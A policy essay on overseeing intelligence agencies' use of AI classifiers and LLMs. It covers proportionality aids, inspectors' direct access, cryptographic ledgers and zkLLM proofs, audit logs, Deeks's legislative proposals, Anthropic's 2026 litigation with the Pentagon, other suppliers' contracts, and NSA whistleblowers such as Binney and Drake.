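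The interviewees disagreed about whether a machine intrudes less than a person. One government lawyer thought it important that software can select material without its "being apparent to human consciousness". A police lawyer said that if you wouldn't let a human do something, you shouldn't let a computer do it either. Janjeva and colleagues left the question open and decided against using a formula to add up the intrusion and reach a verdict. Several interviewees feared that numbers would create false confidence, since an intrusion that is justified when an attack is imminent may be unjustified in a slow investigation.

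Their most useful recommendation for AI is that agencies map how their systems feed into one another and monitor the cumulative intrusion. Agencies usually assess one tool or operation at a time, but a speaker-identification tool and a network-mapping tool can together reveal things that neither could alone. The Dutch ministers rejected a similar idea in 2026. The CTIVD had asked for criteria for when to jointly assess several bulk datasets (large collections mostly about people of no interest to the services). The ministers replied that joint assessment could push datasets that intrude very little on privacy into a stricter category. That is a fair objection to assessing all datasets together, but the CTIVD had only asked for a way to decide when it was necessary.

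The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) is a shorter set of questions from the Technology Advisory Panel, the experts who advise the Commissioner's office (IPCO). It builds on the CETaS framework and follows a model through four stages. It works well on the classifier that scored the freight agent 0.87.

At the concept stage, the agency uses the aid to explain why past cases should predict future ones and why simple rules would not be enough. If the agency's past examples come from one smuggling network that relied on family firms, they are a poor guide to a network that hires ordinary freight agents. The agency also has to weigh false positives, which expose innocent people to surveillance, against false negatives, which may let missile parts through. Earlier CETaS research found that analysts generally consider false negatives more serious and tolerate more false positives under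 pressure, so the agency should expect its staff to prefer a low threshold for flagging.

The development questions cover the data, including whether the training data match the garbled transcripts the classifier will work with. The aid also includes a question about what assurances a supplier has given on where its training data came from.

During operation, people must be able to understand the results and keep up with them. Suppose a classifier flags 5,000 people a month and a proper review takes two hours. Reviewing them all would take 10,000 hours a month, but ten analysts can supply about 1,600. The agency must either raise the threshold for flagging someone or let most reviews become a formality.

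The aid's questions about the last stage, exploitation, concern what happens to the results. One is whether one model's output goes straight into another without human intervention. If the label "probable network member" helps determine the scores of the agent's contacts, a mistake about the agent may give his brother a high score. Another question is how people report errors. If customs officers open a shipment and find only tractor parts, somebody should tell the team that runs the classifier.

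On these answers, the agency could reasonably use the classifier to decide which calls to hear first, with a threshold set to match its staff's capacity, but should keep the label out of reports and other models. However, the aid imposes no requirements. According to the aid, its questions have no correct answers, it is not the legal test of proportionality, and it does not represent IPCO's policy. An agency could record alarming answers and carry on. Janjeva and colleagues cite a warning about this from the 2023 tribunal case on MI5's unlawful storage of data, where the judges said describing a failure as a risk does not excuse an actual breach.

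### Inspectors inside the systems

*Data-driven Intelligence Oversight* (2019), a study by the Berlin think tank interface, identified six European countries whose overseers can already log into an intelligence service's working systems and retrieve whatever data they choose: Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. The British, Danish and Norwegian inspectors use terminals on the agencies' premises, while the Swiss can connect from their own offices.

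British inspectors have used this access at MI5 to take random samples and run keyword searches on the system through which officers apply to see bulk communications data. They could, for example, bring up every application containing the word "journalist" and read the officer's reasons. In 2024, members of the Technology Advisory Panel joined inspections at MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Inspectors also began using a framework to identify AI systems that fall within the Commissioner's remit, including AI features in ordinary office software. The report does not describe the results. In early 2025, IPCO carried out its first inspection using technology that lets inspectors open certain law enforcement records remotely.

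interface proposed software that would do more of the searching. One program would scan a foreign intelligence database for things that filters should have removed, such as phone numbers with the home country's code. Another would examine logs for odd patterns, such as an analyst who suddenly opens far more files than usual. Some software can also replay an analyst's searches in order, which may show that suspicious behaviour was innocent. An AI version could replay the steps of an agent that broke one question into fifty searches. Most of these were proposals, although the CTIVD had said in 2018 that it was exploring automated comparisons of the services' data.

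CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026) has since shown how much direct access can uncover, and its limits. It found the legal safeguards for bulk datasets adequate but their execution poor. In several cases, staff could open restricted data that they were not, or were no longer, authorised to see. Some datasets were handled outside the rules because nobody had recognised them as bulk datasets. The committee also judged that the logs of who had seen which data did not adequately protect against unauthorised use. The ministers promised better logs, as detailed as is technically feasible. Bits of Freedom's *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven't gotten their processes in* (2026), a campaign group's response, adds that the services appear to be training their own AI on this data.

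Some logs are unhelpful because they record only that a file changed, not what changed or who changed it. Emil Bock Greve, who ran the Danish oversight board's secretariat, told interface that overseers have to test the logging tools themselves to make sure the records are complete and correct.

Access also depends on funding and cooperation. IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024, but its budget for the following year fell by about 4%, and it warned that further cuts could make inspections less frequent or less thorough. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to let the Commissioner see certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority, and the Commissioner did not get them until September 2024.

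### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Inspectors can see secret records, but the public has to trust their account of what the records contain. Cryptography could reduce the need for that trust. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system designed for American courts. These courts let police demand people's data from technology companies under orders that often stay sealed for years. A magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, had proposed a public cover sheet for each sealed order. The system is meant to let the public check more than the cover sheet would, while revealing less information.

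Their system uses a public ledger to which participants can add entries but from which nobody can delete them. A judge who signs an order posts a commitment, a string of characters computed from the order and a random number. In one well-known method, the Pedersen commitment,

C = gᵐ hʳ

where m is the order converted into a number, r is the random number, and g and h are fixed public values in a suitable mathematical group. Because r is random, C reveals nothing about the order. When the seal expires, the judge publishes m and r, and anyone can recompute C. She cannot pass off a different order as the original, because to find another m and r that give the same C she would have to solve a problem for which ordinary computers have no practical method.

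When the police send the order to a company, they post a commitment to their request and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true but reveals nothing else. For example, the proof might show the public that the email address in the secret request matches the one in the secret order, without revealing the address. If even a link between two particular documents would reveal too much, the police can prove only that the request matches one of the past month's orders. The company posts a similar proof about the data it hands over. These proofs would catch an officer who altered an order before sending it. The threat is real, since a Brooklyn prosecutor was arrested in 2016 for forging judges' signatures to spy on a love interest.

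The courts can also publish totals without any court revealing its own figures. Suppose one judge has issued 7 orders and another 4, and three servers do the adding, keeping only the last two digits of every sum. The first judge splits her 7 into 52, 81 and 74, which add up to 207, or 07. The second splits his 4 into 30, 95 and 79, which add up to 204, or 04. Each server receives one number from each judge and adds them, giving 82, 76 and 53. Those add up to 211, or 11, the correct total. Nobody can work out either judge's figure from 52 and 30 alone. Frankle and colleagues assigned the adding to the twelve regional appeals courts and showed that it was fast enough for about 900 federal judges. Their version can also answer questions such as how many judges ordered data from Google more than ten times.

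Goldwasser and Park had already proposed, in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, using zero-knowledge proofs for secret law, including the work of the surveillance court. An intelligence agency could adapt the methods by posting commitments to its queries, their written justifications and the lawyers' approvals. The public could then count the posted searches for Americans and verify that each had prior approval, without learning whom the agency had searched for. The public could not verify that any justification was true.

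Mathematics also cannot guarantee that anyone posts an entry. In the courts' system, a company would notice if the police sent it one request and posted another, and could tell the judge. If the company and the police colluded, the ledger would not reveal it. This weakness is worse for AI analysis, because no outside company sees the questions an analyst puts to the agency's own LLM. An inspector with access to the agency's systems would have to compare those questions with the ledger.

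Later research addresses which model produced an answer, a question that matters more for AI. A supplier first commits to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The computer that runs the model then produces a proof that those weights, applied to a given input, gave a given output. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. The proof took up less than 200 kilobytes and kept the weights secret. An overseer could use such a proof to confirm, without seeing the weights, that the agency had used the version that passed its tests and not a later replacement.

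Fifteen minutes is too long to spend on a proof for every question an analyst asks, and the leading models are much larger. An agency could instead save its inputs and produce proofs only for disputed cases. A secure chip that signs a record of the software it loaded would be faster, but the overseer would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Either method might one day let the freight agent's lawyer confirm which model had labeled the agent a member of the network, but it would not show whether the label was correct.

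### Logs that are too long to read and too sensitive to keep

The main practical objection to this record-keeping is that nobody will read the records. In 2019, interface noted that a single system could have hundreds of users and record millions of actions a year, and AI tools will add far more. If 500 analysts each ask 20 questions a day, and each question retrieves 200 passages, the log grows by 2 million entries a day. Software that flags one entry in a thousand as suspicious would produce 2,000 alerts a day. A narrower search might produce none, even when something was wrong. An agency could have an LLM read the log, but the LLM might leave out the entry that mattered.

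The objection is much weaker when an overseer starts from a particular report. To audit the conclusion about the freight agent, she needs only the entries behind it, perhaps 200 passages and 40 calls, which she could review in a few days. A log that is unreadable as a whole can still be useful if someone can extract the entries for one case in order. But she has to know which report to choose, which is a good reason to keep a list of the reports that name people and to sample from it.

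The log is also an attractive target because it records whom the agency suspects, what it has failed to find out and which of its tools make mistakes. A spy inside the agency who copied it would learn more than from most single reports. The Dutch findings suggest that agencies cannot rely on internal access controls to prevent this. Encryption would help, especially if the agency and its overseer each held part of the key, so that neither could open the log alone. The NSA combined encryption with audit trails years ago in its ThinThread design, which it abandoned.

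Deletion is a harder problem. A log that keeps copies of calls would defeat minimisation rules that require the agency to destroy them, but without the copies nobody can rerun the case. The agency could keep a digital fingerprint of each deleted call, a short code computed from the recording, to confirm later whether a surviving copy was the call the tool had used. But if no copy survived, nobody could listen to the call to check the tool's output.

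## The view that new laws and supplier limits are needed

An agency can abandon most of these safeguards whenever it likes. President Biden's conditions on high-impact uses of AI lasted less than 20 months before President Trump rescinded them, which he could do without anyone's agreement. Some critics therefore want Congress to put safeguards into law. Others hope the companies that supply the models will refuse to let agencies use them for certain kinds of surveillance.

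### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, published the best-known argument for legislation as a book in 2025 and summarised it in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. The first black box is the AI model, whose users generally cannot see how it reached a recommendation. The second is the national security system around it, where classification hides decisions from most of the people who might question them. A security clearance gives an overseer access only to the second. A senator with a clearance can open the freight agent's file, but nobody can explain the score in it to her. A computer scientist who could test the classifier probably has no clearance.

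Deeks thinks oversight should establish whether the government acted lawfully and effectively, who is to blame if it did not, and what its reasons were. Suppose American officials rely on the tool's conclusion when they ask a foreign port to seize the agent's cargo. The government lawyer reviewing the request needs to know what data went into the conclusion, but she may be unable to trace it, particularly if a contractor trained the model. A congressional committee assessing whether the seizure was a good idea has to judge the quality of the tool's inference, but may not know that a tool was involved. If the cargo is harmless, the analyst can blame the model, and its supplier can blame the agency's data. Officials could always withhold their reasons by classifying them, but when they rely on the tool, they may be unable to explain a decision because they don't know the reasons for it.

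Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box* reports that the Georgetown law professor Martin Lederman asked whether AI, if it is generally accurate, really differs from the secret techniques that agencies already use. Accurate AI may not, but agencies seldom learn enough about the people they investigate to show that a tool is accurate.

### A law modelled on covert action

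Deeks's main proposal is a framework statute that would set out who must approve high-risk uses of AI and whom they must tell. She models it on the law on covert action. Before the CIA secretly arms a rebel group, for example, the president must approve the operation in a written finding and report it to the intelligence committees. If Congress cannot agree on a framework statute, Deeks would settle for a law requiring the executive to report on its use of AI. She also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent expert staff, since few members of Congress can assess a classifier themselves.

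Deeks wants several executive branch agencies to review a high-risk tool before any of them uses it, as agencies reviewed targeted killings under Presidents Obama and Biden. Lederman's other comment at the panel suggests a weakness in that plan. He said that intelligence officials now have to give the president the intelligence he wants or lose their jobs, and lawyers in that position are unlikely to block a tool the president likes.

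She also looks for help outside the federal government. Foreign allies know something about American tools because they work with the agencies that use them, and they can withhold cooperation. Because the Netherlands bans acting on automated analysis alone, a Dutch officer who received an American tip about the freight agent would have good reason to ask whether it came from a classifier. The public also has some influence, because agencies increasingly buy adapted commercial products from companies that care what their other customers think.

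Faiza Patel, who co-directs the national security programme at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reviewed the book sympathetically in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), but doubted that the covert action model would transfer easily to AI. A covert operation is a distinct event that officials can describe in a report, whereas an AI system may run continuously and produce a stream of conclusions. If Congress asked to hear about every flag, a classifier that flags 5,000 people a month would generate 60,000 notifications a year. Congress would have to choose which decisions to review. It could, for example, ask only about cases in which an automated inference contributed to putting someone on a watchlist or seizing property, which would leave out the great majority of flags.

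Patel was also sceptical about Deeks's call for "radical transparency" from the executive, since agencies could comply with boilerplate. Deeks expected the surveillance court to ask about a system's training data and error rates before approving an individual wiretap, but Patel was not sure it would. She suggested that Congress require agencies to supply this information, and that the court also examine AI in its regular reviews of Section 702. She wanted the agencies' internal privacy offices to have minimum staffing and direct contact with the congressional committees. Direct contact would help only if the committees were interested, and both Patel and Deeks noted that competition with China has made many members of Congress reluctant to slow AI down.

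### Data that agencies buy

The rules on targeting, minimisation and queries mostly govern communications that an agency intercepts, so an agency can avoid those rules by buying records instead. If the freight agent is an American whose weather app sells its users' locations, an agency may be able to buy the data from a broker and learn that he spent two evenings at the buyer's hotel.

*AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (Just Security, 2026), by a Brennan Center author, explains how agencies justify buying data from brokers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location history. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it extended this protection to much shorter periods. Agencies read these rulings as limits on forcing a company to disclose records, so they conclude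 that they don't need a warrant to buy records from a willing broker, even though those records may show the same movements.

The military has bought a lot of this data. Motherboard reported in 2020 that US Special Operations Command had bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and includes some people's browsing histories. But the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in January 2021 that its staff had been permitted to search American phone locations only five times in two and a half years, according to Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* (2026). The low number suggests some restraint, but it dates from when people had to choose each search.

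Older software linked purchased datasets by looking for a shared identifier, such as a phone number. An LLM can also link records by what people wrote and how they wrote it, as Lermen and colleagues showed with anonymous accounts. An official could ask the model to list everyone who fits a characteristic, such as being likely to attend a protest against immigration raids. Errors in the list would be hard to detect. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026), by the same Brennan Center author, points out that if a model flags someone as a future attacker and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something changed the person's mind.

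In 2024, the intelligence agencies adopted a policy that provides extra protection for purchased data if the data are sensitive. But the policy does not say that location data are sensitive. It also lets the agency that wants a dataset decide whether the dataset contains a "substantial" amount of information that identifies Americans, and therefore how carefully to handle the data.

### Rules that LLMs may weaken

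Agencies also intercept many communications outside Section 702. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, lets them collect communications abroad in bulk, without choosing a target first. Under one such programme, the NSA recorded almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. No court supervises this collection, so if the NSA picked up the freight agent's call in this way, the surveillance court would have no say in how the agency used the recording.

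*AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* describes how LLMs could undermine the rules that protect Americans in both kinds of collection. Agencies generally have to delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official states in writing that it serves a foreign intelligence purpose. People used to have to write these justifications, which limited their number, but an LLM could draft thousands. An official who received 2,000 of them in a 40-hour week would have at most 72 seconds for each.

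Masking has a different weakness. A report might call the freight agent "USP1", and an analyst who wants his name has to file a request, which leaves a record. But if she gives an LLM ten reports about the buyer's suppliers, the ports, dates and cargoes in them may be enough for it to work out who USP1 is, and she would learn his name without filing a request. Query rules have a similar weakness, because a model that searches by meaning can return an American's messages even if nobody typed his name.

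These are predictions about what LLMs make possible. There is no public evidence that an agency has used one to unmask people or keep data longer, and an agency could prevent some of this by restricting which reports a model can read. The Brennan Center author wants Congress to make agencies show that their retention, masking and query rules still work when they use LLMs. That seems reasonable, and it would be fairly easy to do for masking, because an agency could give a model old reports with the names removed and count how many names it recovers.

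Privacy International objects more broadly to Britain's national security exemptions, because they remove protections that are most useful to people who cannot see what an agency has inferred about them. The judicial commissioners' approval of warrants does not replace those protections, because an agency does not need a new warrant to draw a new inference from data it already holds.

### Where the bills stand

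Congress has come closest to acting on purchased data. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped federal agencies from buying certain records that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. It passed the House in 2024 with support from both parties, but the Senate did not take it up. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a broader bipartisan bill, contains similar restrictions and was pending in July 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

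These bills would mainly limit what information agencies can obtain. They would do little to help the freight agent if the NSA had intercepted his calls lawfully and a model had then drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The Brennan Center supports the Government Surveillance Reform Act, but its author says lawmakers must also address the use of LLMs on Americans' data. The House committee's 2027 intelligence bill addresses AI directly, but mostly by funding more of it and coordinating its use.

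The debate over renewing Section 702, which lapsed in June, gives Congress another opportunity to legislate. In *Claude and the Constitution*, former government officials who consider Section 702 indispensable suggest questions for members to ask before renewing it. One is whether the surveillance court has received a full description of every AI system the programme uses. Congress could make that disclosure a condition of renewal without deciding how the systems should work.

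A detailed law on AI might soon be out of date, however. Section 702 defines a query by its "terms", and lawyers already argue about how this applies to software that searches by meaning. A law that listed the tests an LLM must pass might not fit whatever replaces LLMs. At the Virginia panel, Asaf Lubin and, to a lesser extent, Alan Rozenshtein expected systems that outperform people at most tasks to arrive soon, which would overturn many of today's assumptions about governing AI. This is a good reason to write the law around decisions instead of technologies. The covert action law has lasted for decades because it applies to the president's decision to act, whatever methods the CIA uses.

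Secrecy is a more serious difficulty, since smugglers who knew what a classifier looks for could evade it. But most of the reports Deeks proposes would go to committees that already handle classified information. Patel notes that the government has released edited versions of many surveillance court opinions about programmes it once kept entirely secret, so it can probably disclose more about AI to the public than it does. An agency could publish a classifier's error rate but not the features it uses, since the error rate would help smugglers much less.

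### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company can set limits without waiting for Congress. In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic tried to keep its bans on using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under contract terms that allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence but prohibited those two uses. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them, but not those two bans.

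On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the company's restrictions. He said he would otherwise designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused two days later in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but objected to mass domestic surveillance, some forms of which he said were legal only because the law had not kept up with AI. His example was the purchase of Americans' location and browsing records, which AI could assemble into a picture of anyone's life.

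Bang and Gallagher, citing the New York Times, report in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance* that Anthropic agreed to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but would not agree to the analysis of bulk commercial data about Americans. If that is right, Anthropic's restriction would not have protected the freight agent, even if he were American, because his call with a foreign target is the kind of material the company was willing to let Claude analyse.

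On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him to say "I think we are very close here" on a contract.

Hegseth had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin considered a law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August she ruled that Anthropic did not fit this description, that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that the company should have had a chance to respond first. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to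 choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September under a broader law from 2018. It held by two votes to one that this law covers the risk that anyone may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to perform its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government disliked.

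Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that the appeals court did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower statute. But Lin found that the Pentagon was retaliating for Anthropic's public statements, while the appeals judges found that it was responding to the company's refusal of a contract term.

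Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, since it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). No decision had emerged by early December.

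For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but the appeals ruling does not bar other parts of the government from using the model. The exclusion may not be complete even inside the Pentagon. Lin cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company was too dangerous to have as a supplier.

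### What the other suppliers agreed to

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract on 27 February, the same day as Hegseth's announcement, and published part of the text the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The original version allowed "all lawful purposes" and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, wording that seemed to permit monitoring with some constraints.

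According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on new wording after widespread criticism but had not formally signed it as of 3 March. Under it, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including through purchased data. On paper, this addresses Amodei's main example, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a gap. If an analyst studies the foreign buyer and the model infers an American freight agent's politics in the process, the Pentagon could say that nobody set out to monitor the agent.

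Another part of the amendment mattered more for intelligence analysis. The Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under this contract and would need a new agreement to use them. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the changes but said that people should not have to trust AI companies or intelligence agencies for their safety, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*.

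Google's contract appears to be weaker than OpenAI's. It allows "any lawful purpose" and says Google's technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance and "should not be used for" it. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to legal experts, this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, said Google must also adjust its safety settings if they prevent a lawful use. He added that OpenAI had published less of its contract than was known of Google's, so the unseen parts might weaken OpenAI's promises.

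By May 2026 the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, to use their AI on classified networks. A limit that only one supplier insists on will achieve little if the customer can choose from eight others. The exclusion of Anthropic may also discourage the others from insisting on limits. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk becoming a "national security threat" too.

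### What a supplier can see

Even a strict contract is of limited use if the supplier cannot tell when the customer breaks it. Lin's order found that Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude, read the Pentagon's prompts or enforce its own restrictions by technical means. The military version of Claude gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. The company may instead learn about Claude's use through its business partners. After American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, an Anthropic executive reportedly asked the contractor Palantir about Claude's role in the operation. The Pentagon later cited the conversation as a reason to distrust the company, although Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic did not object to that use.

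OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its limits because its models run only in the cloud, where it operates its own safety software and has staff with security clearances. That software might well catch a request for a list of protest organisers. But a request to summarise forty calls about freight looks much the same whether the caller is Russian or American, and whether or not the agency intercepted the calls lawfully. To distinguish these cases, OpenAI's staff would need to know where the calls came from, which an agency might refuse to tell them. If they found a violation, they could not tell the public without disclosing classified information.

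A supplier can also learn from the press how a customer is using its services, as Microsoft did with Israel. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing a vast collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated using its own business records, without reading the customer's files, and found evidence supporting parts of the story. In September it cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. This is the clearest case of a supplier withdrawing services over surveillance, but Microsoft acted only after journalists had found sources willing to talk. The Guardian also reported that Unit 8200 had moved the calls elsewhere within days of the first story. Microsoft could not make the unit delete the calls or correct anything it had inferred from them.

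### Whether a company should set the limits

The government's main objection is that private companies should not decide how a country defends itself. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its restrictions if officials phoned to ask, which would be a poor arrangement in an emergency. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, is more moderate. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thinks a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses.

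This objection has merit. Voters cannot remove Amodei, and another executive might restrict a model to protect a foreign customer or help a political ally. But companies have always been able to decline work, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The objection is also weaker because Congress never approved the bulk analysis of purchased data. The House voted to restrict such purchases and the Senate never voted on the bill, so the analysis is "lawful" largely because no law prohibits it.

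The government also argued that it could not rely on a model whose workings it could not see. Michael's memo warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party". At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any similar AI model. If officials cannot be sure such a model will work when needed, they should worry at least as much about whether its inferences are right, and changing suppliers will not help with that.

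### The employees who resigned

Some of the suppliers' staff tried to impose limits that their employers would not. In 2018, employee protests and resignations led Google to give up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. In 2026, close to 600 employees signed a letter against the new contract, and the number later grew to about a thousand, but Google went ahead. A former employee told Nolan that layoffs have weakened the staff's position and that Google has closed many of the internal forums staff had used to organise. Deeks said at the Virginia panel that she too had become more pessimistic about technology companies as a check.

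Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics team, resigned in March 2026 over its Pentagon contract. She said AI had an important role in national security, but that OpenAI should have thought harder about surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and about weapons that kill without human authorisation. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent about two months trying to prevent Google's contract and proposed alternative terms to management. Google signed, and before leaving he wrote that the company could not veto the government's uses and had agreed to change its safety filters on request.

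Kalinowski worked on hardware and Turner on AI research, and neither was an intelligence analyst. They objected to what the contracts allowed, since people in their jobs do not see the intercepts an agency gives a model or the reports the model produces.

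## The view of analysts who refused or left the work

Some people who handled the intercepts have also objected, and several lost their careers over it. Some objected that there was no limit on whom an agency could watch, some that innocent people were harmed, and others that the work was split among so many people that nobody was accountable for the result. The complaint most relevant to AI is about having to vouch for a conclusion one cannot check. Few of the famous cases raise it, because most predate LLMs and are about whom an agency spies on and why.

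### ThinThread

William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis retired from the NSA in late 2001. Binney was a mathematician and technical director, Wiebe a senior analyst, and Loomis a cryptologist who had joined in 1964. They had worked on ThinThread, a program that gathered internet and phone traffic and picked out messages an analyst might want to read. Loomis says in Frontline's December 2013 interview, *Edward Loomis*, that his team built ThinThread for less than $3 million and that a couple of dozen analysts tried it in 2000.

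Gorman (2006) reported in the Baltimore Sun that ThinThread would also have encrypted data that identified Americans and automatically monitored how analysts handled what they saw. Analysts could have asked for decryption only after finding evidence of a threat. ThinThread's supporters therefore present it as proof that the NSA could have had both better intelligence and privacy.

Loomis's own account is more complicated. An NSA lawyer would not approve the feature that detected Americans because he was not convinced it was completely accurate and preferred that people do the checking. The agency's general counsel also thought that encrypting identities would create an illegal pen register, a record of whom someone contacts. Binney had a programmer add the encryption over a weekend anyway, and Loomis heard about it only after he retired. They had meant to give the key to the surveillance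 court but never did, so the encryption ran only in a small local test.

Nobody knows whether it would have held up across the whole agency. The monitoring might have caught an analyst who looked up an ex-girlfriend, but it would not have shown whether the program was right about who was suspicious. Like the analyst with the freight agent, the lawyer who distrusted the filter had to answer for a program's judgments about people without knowing how often it was wrong.

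The NSA cancelled ThinThread in August 2001 in favour of Trailblazer, a far more expensive project. After the attacks of 11 September, the agency began collecting Americans' communications and phone records without warrants, under a programme code-named Stellar Wind. *Latest Glenn Greenwald Scoop Vindicates One Of The Original NSA Whistleblowers* (Kelly, 2013) reports that Binney resigned because he "could not stay after the NSA began purposefully violating the Constitution". He says the agency used ThinThread to spy on Americans. WNYC's *'Frontline' Doc Explores How Sept. 11 Created Today's NSA* reports that Wiebe left partly for the same reason.

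Loomis is often grouped with them, but he left because he thought cancelling ThinThread was a stupid decision. He had attended 34 meetings with NSA lawyers and oversight staff to ask for looser rules on collecting internet traffic. When Binney and Wiebe told him that the agency was spying on Americans, he thought they were conspiracy theorists. He changed his mind only in June 2013, when he saw a court order that Snowden had leaked.

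Binney also objects on practical grounds. He told British lawmakers in January 2016 that bulk collection overwhelms analysts and so makes threats harder to find (Human Rights Watch, 2016). He prefers the approach he described on Democracy Now!, which starts from a known terrorist and follows contacts out to two degrees. Even that can reach about 10,000 people if the suspect has 100 contacts and each of them has 100 more. His point about volume is also somewhat weaker now that software can read what analysts cannot, though analysts must then trust the software's choice of what to show them.

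### Thomas Drake

Thomas Drake's first day shadowing the head of signals intelligence at the NSA was 11 September 2001. In Frontline's *Thomas Drake*, he says that within weeks he proposed installing ThinThread at the agency's 18 most important counterterrorism sites. His boss, Maureen Baginski, replied that "they've gone with a different program". Meanwhile, colleagues were telling him they had orders to point equipment meant for foreign networks at American ones.

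In early October Drake phoned Vito Potenza, an NSA lawyer. By Drake's account, Potenza told him that the White House had authorised the programme and that he should stop asking questions. Potenza has since said that he would probably have cut such a conversation short. Drake then went to congressional staff, including Diane Roark, who followed the NSA for the House intelligence committee.

In September 2002 Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark signed a complaint to the Pentagon's inspector general. Drake was the unnamed senior official in the complaint, as he explained on Democracy Now!. The hotline took only unclassified complaints, so the signatories could not mention the secret surveillance and complained about waste on Trailblazer instead. Loomis adds that three of them also had a less noble motive. They had started a company to sell a version of ThinThread and believed the NSA was scaring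 off their customers.

Drake finally went to the press in 2006. He sent Gorman information about Trailblazer and ThinThread that he says was all unclassified, though he knew that contacting her broke the agency's rules. By then the FBI was looking for whoever had told the New York Times about the warrantless surveillance. In July 2007 its agents searched the homes of all four people who had signed the complaint. About 14 agents spent five hours in Loomis's house. Loomis lost his security clearance the same day, and for six years nobody told him why. The FBI searched Drake's home that November.

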